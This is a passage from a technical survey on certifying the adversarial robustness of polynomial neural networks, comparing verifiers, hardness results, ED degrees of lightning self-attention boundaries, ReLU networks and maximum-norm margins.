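| STL10, 4 | 1/255 | 38.1 | 0 | 14.7 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 2,481 |

Interval arithmetic verified nothing. VPN came close to the upper limit in most rows, but it left 14% of the images undecided for the quartic CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255. DeepT-Fast was much faster, taking 26 seconds on the first 360 STL10 images, compared with about 41 minutes for VPN. In a separate comparison of the bounds on MNIST for degrees 2 to 7, the convex bound was the tightest at small radii, but interval arithmetic matched it when degree and radius were both large. According to the paper, VPN does not scale to high degrees and could not yet handle the best deep polynomial networks of the time.

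### Why no method is fast on every network

The three-input example comes from the maximum-cut problem for graphs, which is NP-hard. For a graph with one input per vertex, B is a constant plus the sum of x_i x_j over all edges. At a corner of the cube, the signs of the inputs divide the vertices into two groups. An edge contributes −1 if the division cuts it, meaning that it connects the two groups, and 1 otherwise. Minimising B therefore means finding the division that cuts the most edges. In the example, the graph is a triangle, and no division cuts all three edges.

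A verifier that decides ℓ∞ robustness for every quadratic network could therefore solve maximum cut, so it cannot run in polynomial time unless P = NP. Awasthi and colleagues start from a version of maximum cut with arbitrary edge weights, which is hard even to approximate. The best known polynomial-time algorithms for it come within a factor of order log n of the optimum. For a quadratic without linear terms, this becomes a factor of √(log n) in the radius, so a large improvement on their algorithm is unlikely. They also prove that learning robust degree-2 classifiers is hard. If the classifier must be robust at the full radius, a learner cannot efficiently find even one with a constant error below one quarter, although the learning problem takes polynomial time without the robustness requirement.

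In the Euclidean norm, quadratic networks are easy, but a second layer of squares is enough to make the problem NP-hard. This follows from a theorem of Motzkin and Straus about cliques, which are sets of vertices that are all connected to one another. If y₁, …, y_n are nonnegative and add up to 1, the largest value of the sum of y_i y_j over all edges is ½(1 − 1/ω), where ω is the size of the largest clique. Substituting y_i = x_i² turns the condition on the y_i into ‖x‖ = 1. Now let

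B(x) = c − Σ x_i² x_j², summed over all edges,

with c between ½(1 − 1/k) and ½(1 − 1/(k + 1)). The prediction at the origin is robust at radius 1 exactly when the graph has no clique of k + 1 vertices. The first layer of the network computes the squares x_i², and the second produces their products, because 4y_i y_j = (y_i + y_j)² − (y_i − y_j)².

This hardness affects every complete method. Homotopy continuation can need many paths, the hierarchy a high order, and branch and bound many boxes. But worst-case hardness doesn't make every trained network difficult to verify, and VPN decided most images in its tests.

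### The methods side by side

The table includes the method of Alexandr and colleagues for comparison. The guarantees assume exact arithmetic.

| Method | Output | Guarantee | Norm | Largest input tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homotopy continuation | Margin | Exact if the nearest point is smooth and the solver finds every critical point | Euclidean | 8 | Number of paths, at least the ED degree |
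| Interval bounds | Yes or undecided | Sound | ℓ∞ | 27,648 | One pass through the network |
| Semidefinite relaxation, degree 2 | Certificate or a nearby adversarial example | Sound; radius within a factor of order √(log n) | ℓ∞ | 784, as an attack on a ReLU network | Matrix with n + 1 rows |
| Sums of squares with KKT equations | Lower bound on the margin | Sound if the nearest point is smooth; exact at some finite order if the ideal is also radical | Euclidean | 5 variables, not a network | Matrix size at the required order |
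| VPN | Yes or no | Sound and complete without a time limit | ℓ∞ | 27,648 | Number of boxes |

The methods can't be ranked by the input sizes they handle. VPN can handle images because it only has to check robustness at one small radius, instead of computing the margin, and because it can discard a whole box without locating its critical points. The methods also use different norms. A box of half-width r contains the Euclidean ball of radius r, but its corners are at distance r√n from the center.

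Alexandr and colleagues did not test any other verifier, but their cubic networks with eight inputs would allow a fair speed comparison, since the order-2 matrix for those networks has only 45 rows. VPN's bounds apply to any twice-differentiable network, and VPN could handle the Euclidean norm by covering the ball with boxes and discarding those that lie entirely outside it.

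## Attention modules, ReLU networks and other norms

The critical system applies to any classifier whose score differences are polynomials, even if its layers don't compute powers. Alexandr and colleagues use it to study a simplified form of attention. ReLU networks are only piecewise polynomial, and most other activations can only be approximated by polynomials, so both need extra work. Replacing the Euclidean norm also changes the system, and the maximum norm splits it into many smaller systems.

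### Attention without softmax

An attention module takes t tokens, vectors of d numbers that each represent a piece of the input. They form the columns x₁, …, x_t of a d × t matrix X. (Here d is the embedding dimension, not the activation degree.) For each token x_i, the module computes a score x_jᵀAx_i for every token x_j, converts the scores into weights and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors Vx_j. The matrix A has rank at most a, and V has d′ rows. Standard attention uses softmax to compute the weights. Lightning self-attention uses the scores themselves as weights, which gives

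φ(X) = VX(XᵀAX).

Every entry of φ(X) is a sum of products of three entries of X. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) studies stacks of l such modules, which have degree 3^l. Leaving out the softmax also saves time, because the product can be regrouped as V(XXᵀ)AX, so that computation time grows in proportion to t instead of t².

A two-class linear readout multiplies the outputs by weights and adds a bias to each score. Subtracting the two scores gives

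B(X) = tr(CXXᵀAX) + β,

where the trace tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and the t × d matrix C combines V with the readout weights. The boundary is therefore a cubic hypersurface in N = dt variables. With d = 1 and two tokens, for example, B = (x₁² + x₂²)(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) + β.

### Counts far below the generic cubic

A generic cubic in N variables has ED degree 3(2^N − 1). Alexandr and colleagues used monodromy to compute the ED degree of attention boundaries with up to ten variables. For N = 4, the values range from 7 to 39, compared with 45 for a generic cubic. For N = 10, they range from 7 to 1,155, compared with 3,069 for a generic cubic. The table lists some of these values, with one column for each pair (d′, a).

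| Tokens t | Embedding d | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | Generic cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 17 | 28 | 33 | 39 | 45 |
| 3 | 2 | 17 | 46 | 39 | 99 | 189 |
| 5 | 2 | 17 | 50 | 39 | 117 | 3,069 |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 49 | 67 | 132 | 189 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 56 | 85 | 359 | 765 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 56 | 88 | 481 | 3,069 |

Alexandr and colleagues describe three patterns in the ED degree. It depends on how N splits into t and d, and usually grows faster with d. It stops growing with N when the ranks are low, and with d′ once d′ reaches t.

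The formula for B explains the last pattern. The rank p of C is at most the smallest of d′, t and d. Once d′ reaches the smaller of t and d, C can be any t × d matrix, and a larger d′ produces no new boundaries. With five tokens and d = 2, this threshold is d′ = 2.

Low rank limits the effect of d because it turns the boundary into a cylinder. If C has rank p and A has rank a, B depends on the tokens only through their components in p + 2a directions. Once d exceeds p + 2a, rotating the coordinates removes the other directions, so the count no longer changes with d. In the table, the counts in column (1, 1) stop growing at d = 3 and those in column (2, 1) at d = 4.

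The number of tokens also has a limited effect, but for a different reason. For d = 1, B is |x|²(w·x) + β, so the boundary is a surface of revolution around the direction w. A perpendicular from a generic test point to this surface stays in the plane through the test point and the axis, so the problem is two-dimensional for two or more tokens. Alexandr and colleagues list this case as a cylinder, but it is not one, because B depends on every coordinate.

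For general d, we can write B as tr(XC · XXᵀ · A) + β. The rows of X are vectors in t dimensions, and rotating them leaves both XC and XXᵀ unchanged if the rotation fixes the column space of C. By the same reasoning, the rows of every critical point lie in a space of p + d dimensions, so tokens beyond p + d add no critical points. For d = 2, the limit is three tokens when p = 1 and four when p = 2. The computed values agree with this. With (d′, a) = (2, 1), the count is 46 for three tokens and 50 for both four and five.

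These limits explain where the count stops growing, but not how fast it grows before then. No general formula is known for values such as 481 or 1,155. They come from monodromy, which can stop before finding every solution.

### Why the counts fall short

Sparse polynomials may partly explain why the boundaries have fewer critical points, as Alexandr and colleagues suggest, but not when there are two tokens. *Algebraic Invariants of Lightning Self-Attention* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) counts the cubic monomials that can occur in the outputs, and its formula shows that all of them can occur when t = 2. The scaled Fermat cubics have fewer monomials and still attain the full ED degree. For larger t the outputs are sparse, with 140 of the 220 cubic monomials when t = 5 and d = 2.

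In small cases, the boundary's behaviour at infinity explains the whole difference between the generic count and the computed value. With one token and d′ = a = 1, B is a product of three linear functions plus a constant. In three variables, the three planes cross in pairs at infinity and create three singular points. Each point lowers the generic count of 21 by three, and together they reduce it to the computed value of 12. Alexandr and colleagues state that this value holds for every d ≥ 2, but for d = 2 the boundary is a plane cubic, whose ED degree is at most 9.

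For d = 1, the two-dimensional problem involves a plane cubic that passes, at infinity, through the complex directions (1, i) and (1, −i), where the squared length x₁² + x₂² is zero. Passing through these directions reduces the cubic's ED degree from 9 to the computed 7, just as it reduces a circle's from 4 to 2.

The boundary with t = d = d′ = a = 2 has no singular points at infinity, but it is tangent to the set of directions with zero squared length at six complex points there. Each tangency reduces the number of critical points by one, which gives 45 − 6 = 39.

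### Chambers of test points

The ED discriminant divides the space of test points into chambers, each with a constant number of real critical points. Alexandr and colleagues used a parameter homotopy to map these chambers for an attention module with random weights, t = d = 2, d′ = a = 1 and ED degree 17. Since 17 is odd and non-real critical points come in conjugate pairs, the number of real ones is always odd, so there is at least one.

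Their plots show 6 × 6 windows of two-dimensional slices. One window is shifted away from the origin to include a chamber with nine real critical points. Each slice has 15,000 test points spaced about 0.05 apart, so the sampling could miss a much narrower chamber.

*A Numerical Study of Robustness Verification for Lightning Self-Attention*, a paper for ICML 2026, covers the same two computations: ED degrees for many architectures and chamber slices for a small one. It also finds solution counts far below those of generic cubics. It counts solutions for random weights and does not certify a trained transformer.

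### What makes trained attention hard to certify

Liao (2022) identified the softmax and the products of variables in attention as obstacles to exact verification of transformers. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the products are the main difficulty. The task is to bound a linear function of one attention head's output as its input tokens vary. This is NP-hard over boxes, even with two tokens, if the query (the token for which the head computes its output) can vary along with the others. If the query is fixed, one can compute the exact worst case over boxes and ellipsoids in polynomial time, even with the softmax.

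Lightning attention keeps the products, so removing the softmax does not make the general problem easy. But fixing the query simplifies it as well. Suppose that the readout uses only the output at position i and that x_i is fixed. Then

B = Σ_j (q·x_j)(r·x_j) + constant,

with q and r fixed vectors and the sum over the other tokens. This is a quadratic polynomial. Every token contributes the same two nonzero eigenvalues, ½(q·r + |q||r|) and ½(q·r − |q||r|), so by the theorem for quadratic boundaries the ED degree is generically 4 for any number of tokens. The nearest boundary point then requires only a one-dimensional search for the multiplier.

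Ataei's certificates for a varying query come from a relaxation whose error grows with the square of the perturbation radius. He tested them on GPT-2 small, a trained language model with softmax attention, and they were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. CROWN is an established method that propagates linear bounds. The perturbations apply to a head's normalised input tokens, so a certificate covers that head's contribution, not the whole model's prediction.

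*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) constructs robust-by-design networks using linear attention with normalised weights. For each query, one dominant key must have at least ρ times the total weight of all the others. The other keys then have at most 1/(1 + ρ) of the weight, so the output stays close to the dominant key's value vector. This bounds how far the output can move, and the prediction is robust if the predicted class's original lead is larger than any resulting change in the scores. Unlike planted adversarial examples, such instances test whether a verifier can certify inputs known to be safe.

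### ReLU networks

A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its input. For a fixed pattern of active units, the network is an affine function, and the inputs with that pattern form a region with flat sides. The boundary between two classes therefore consists of flat pieces, normally at most one per region. Each piece lies in a hyperplane, which has ED degree 1. Proposition 2.1 holds for every continuous classifier, so the margin is still the smallest distance to a tie between the predicted class and a rival.

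The difficulty therefore comes from the number of pieces rather than the number of solutions on each piece. One layer of h units divides n-dimensional space into at most C(h, 0) + C(h, 1) + … + C(h, n) pieces. With eight inputs and ten units, this bound is 1,013, not far from the ED degree of 765 for a cubic network of the same size. With 8,000 units, the bound rises to about 4 × 10²⁶, while the ED degree of the cubic network is still 765. A verifier for radius ε can ignore pieces farther than ε from the input being certified.

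Dropping perpendiculars to the boundary is not enough to find the margin of a ReLU network. For example, ReLU units can compute B = |x₁| − x₂ because |x₁| = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁). The boundary B = 0 is V-shaped, and its nearest point to (0, −1) is the corner at the origin, at distance 1. The perpendiculars from (0, −1) to the lines x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁ end at (−½, −½) and (½, −½) respectively, and neither point is on the boundary. A cusp in the boundary of a polynomial network can cause the same failure, but cusps are exceptional, whereas ReLU boundaries usually have corners. A verifier can find the nearest point of each flat piece, including its edges and corners, by solving a convex quadratic program.

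Alexandr and colleagues note that the ED discriminant of each flat piece is empty. The nearest point changes abruptly only when it switches from one piece to another. They suggest networks with polynomial spline activations as an intermediate case, where the boundary has many pieces, each of which can have several critical points.

### Approximating other activations

We can certify a network with an activation such as ReLU or GELU by approximating it with a polynomial network and accounting for the error. Let g be the original network's score difference and B the polynomial approximation of g, and suppose that |g − B| ≤ δ everywhere within distance R of the test point ξ. Then g is positive wherever B > δ in this ball. If B(ξ) > δ, we can therefore compute the distance from ξ to the set B = δ instead of B = 0. The original network's prediction is certified for every radius below both this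 distance and R.

Only the constant term of the critical system changes, so a generic network keeps the same ED degree. The distance to the set B = −δ is an upper bound on the margin, because g is zero or negative there. Suppose the example network with the hyperbola approximates another network to within δ = 0.1. At (0, 1), the distances to the two sets are 0.0951 and 0.1148. If the error bound holds within 0.1148 of this point, the true margin lies between these two distances.

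With one hidden layer, δ is easy to calculate. The input to unit i stays within R‖w_i‖ of its value at ξ. If the polynomial approximates the activation to within e on all these ranges, then δ = e·Σ|α_i| is a valid bound, where α_i is the difference between unit i's two output weights. In a deeper network, later layers can amplify the error, so the bound must also account for this amplification.

For ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1, the best quadratic approximation is ½t² + ½t + 1/16, with a largest error of 1/16. With ten hidden units and every α_i equal to 1 or −1, this gives δ = 0.625, so the method cannot certify a lead smaller than that. Raising the degree reduces the error slowly because ReLU has a kink at zero. Reaching an error of about 0.01 takes degree 14, and a generic wide network with eight inputs and an activation of that degree has about 950 million critical points. Smooth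 activations such as GELU need a much lower degree for the same accuracy. Encrypted networks need no correction because they run the polynomial itself.

Attention that involves division can still lead to a polynomial equation. In the fourth-power attention of Wang and colleagues, the normalising sums are positive unless every score is zero, so we can multiply the equation for a tie between two classes by these sums to remove the division. If the readout uses a single position and the attention is linear apart from its weights, the result is a polynomial equation of degree 9 in the tokens.

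### The maximum norm

For the maximum norm, which VPN uses, the nearest point solves a different problem:

minimise r subject to B(x) = 0 and |x_i − ξ_i| ≤ r for every i.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the points at distance r from ξ form the surface of a cube. As r grows, the cube first touches the decision boundary B = 0 at a corner, on an edge or on a larger face, and each case has its own equations. On a given face, some coordinates have moved by exactly r, each up or down, while the others are free. The KKT conditions require ∂B/∂x_j = 0 for every free coordinate j, because otherwise changing x_j slightly would allow a smaller r. Together with B = 0, these conditions give as many equations as unknowns, which are the free coordinates and r.

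Opposite faces give the same equations with the sign of r reversed, so an n-dimensional cube requires (3^n − 1)/2 systems. For a pair of faces with k fixed coordinates and a generic B of degree D, there are D(D−1)^(n−k) complex solutions. Adding up all the pairs gives

(D/2)·[(D + 1)^n − (D − 1)^n].

With eight inputs, the count is 6,560 for a quadratic and 97,920 for a cubic, compared with 16 and 765 in the Euclidean norm. The exponential growth for quadratics is consistent with the NP-hardness of verifying them over boxes.

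The example network at (0, 1) gives four systems with eight solutions in total. The two pairs of corners give four boundary points, at distances of 0.082, 0.188, 0.760 and 4.082. Fixing only x₁ gives two more real solutions, and fixing only x₂ gives two complex ones. The margin is 0.082, the value found earlier.

One of the real solutions with x₁ fixed is (−0.054, 0.315), for which the equations give r = −0.054. But x₂ has moved by 0.685, so the point is not on the corresponding face of the cube. A verifier that used |r| as the margin would report a value that is too small. It can avoid this by computing the maximum-norm distance to every real solution and taking the smallest.

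Bounds on the gradient can rule out most faces. Within maximum-norm distance 0.1 of (0, 1), ∂B/∂x₁ lies between −9.8 and −6.2, and ∂B/∂x₂ between 3.2 and 4.8. Neither derivative can be zero, so the nearest point must be at a corner, and their signs imply that x₁ increases and x₂ decreases there. The margin is then the positive root of the quadratic equation 1 − 12r − 3r² = 0.

### Other polyhedral norms

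The maximum norm and the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes in all the coordinates, are both polyhedral norms, meaning that their unit balls have flat faces. Alexandr and colleagues leave other metrics as an open direction. *Algebraic Distance Optimization in Polyhedral Norms* (Duarte, Kaihnsa and colleagues, 2026) studies the underlying geometry for general algebraic sets.

At a smooth point of a hypersurface, the gradient determines one pair of opposite faces of the unit ball. For the maximum norm, whose unit ball is a cube, a gradient without zero entries determines a pair of opposite corners. For example, at the point (2, 4) of the parabola x₂ = x₁², the gradient of x₂ − x₁² is (−4, 1). A gradient with a single nonzero entry determines a pair of opposite facets, the cube's largest faces.

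Points whose gradient corresponds to a facet can be nearest to a full-dimensional region of test points. On the unit circle, (0, 1) is the nearest point in the maximum norm to (−1, 2) and to every other point in the cone x₂ − 1 ≥ |x₁|. In the Euclidean norm, it is nearest only to points on the vertical line through it. *Voronoi diagrams of algebraic varieties under polyhedral norms* (2022) bounds the number of points with full-dimensional regions by a multiple of the degree of the dual variety, which describes the tangent hyperplanes of the set. For a generic hypersurface of degree D, there are at most D(D−1)^(n−1) candidates for each pair of opposite facets. For the circle, the two pairs give the candidates (±1, 0) and (0, ±1).

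These candidates do not depend on the test point, so a verifier could compute them once for each pair of classes and reuse them for every input. It would still have to solve the systems for the lower-dimensional faces separately for each test point.

A Euclidean margin also gives a certificate in the maximum norm, without solving any of these systems. If no coordinate changes by more than r, the Euclidean distance is at most r√n, so dividing the Euclidean margin by √n gives a safe radius. For the example network at (0, 1), this radius is 0.074, while the true margin is 0.082. With 784 inputs, the divisor is 28, and the certified radius can be far below the true margin.
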